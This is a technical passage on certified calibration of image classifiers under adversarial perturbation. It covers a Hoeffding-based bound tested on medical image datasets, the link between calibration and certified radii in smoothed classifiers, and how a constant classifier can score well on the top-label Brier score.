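Suppose L = 0.3 and R = 0.1, and a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has a clean miscalibration of 0.05. Since LR = 0.03, images with confidences from 0.83 to 0.87 qualify. If there are 200 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sampling error of √(ln(2/0.05)/400), or about 0.10, with a failure probability of 5%. The bound is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.18.

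This is an estimate rather than a certificate, because the gradient describes the network only at the image. If the confidence changes faster a short distance away, an attack can move it by more than L·R. If L were a true bound, an attack couldn't change the predicted labels in bins above 0.5, because the predicted class would keep more than half of the probability. In lower bins it could still change labels and therefore the accuracy, which the sampling term doesn't account for.

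Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 medical image datasets at R = 0.1, using random noise and four standard attacks. On the eight datasets whose test images resembled the training images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of the bins. Two simpler methods use the miscalibration measured on perturbed images as the bound, and their bounds held in fewer than half of the bins. CalCErt's bound was less reliable on the other three datasets. With a ResNet-18, it held in only 23% to 57% of the bins, depending on the attack.

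The share of bins in which a bound holds means little on its own, since a bound of 1 would always hold. On the eight easier datasets, the bound for two of the networks differed from the measured miscalibration by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. A bin with a true miscalibration of 0.1 might therefore get a bound of about 0.5, which is too loose for most medical decisions.

### Does better calibration come with larger radii?

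Good calibration doesn't imply large certified radii. A smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 that is 60% confident in every prediction, and right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. If its confidence is the vote share, every certified radius is only about 0.13.

Training for robustness can also make calibration worse. In Emde and colleagues' tests without an attack, adversarial training raised the calibration error from 3.1% to 20.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.7% to 9.0% on ImageNet. But they cite another study that found robust networks to be better calibrated.

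Among their smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, those with higher certified accuracy tend to have better certified calibration at small radii but worse certified calibration at large radii. For example, two classifiers with σ = 0.5 have certified accuracies of 37.2% and 26.9% at radius 1.0, but the more accurate one has a worse certified Brier score (0.47, compared with 0.22). Emde and colleagues suggest that training for large margins makes classifiers overconfident. Another possible cause is that a classifier with fewer certificates leaves more of the difficult inputs out of its score.

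Even the constant classifier, which ignores its input, can have excellent certified calibration. On ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time, so if its confidence is always just over 10%, its ECE is close to zero. Its confidence never changes, so l and u are both about 0.1, and its certified Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 at every radius. At radius 1.0, this is far better than the 0.25 that calibration training achieved.

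The top-label Brier score allows this because a wrong label with low confidence adds almost nothing to it. Even without an attack, a calibrated classifier with 80% accuracy and 0.8 confidence on every input scores 0.16, which is worse than the constant classifier's 0.09. The original Brier score adds up the squared errors for all ten class probabilities. On that version, the constant classifier scores 0.90 and the accurate one about 0.36, assuming it spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the other classes. Certifying the original score would require bounds on every class's probability. Kumar and colleagues' method can provide them, but the evaluator would have to divide the failure probability α among the classes, which loosens each bound.
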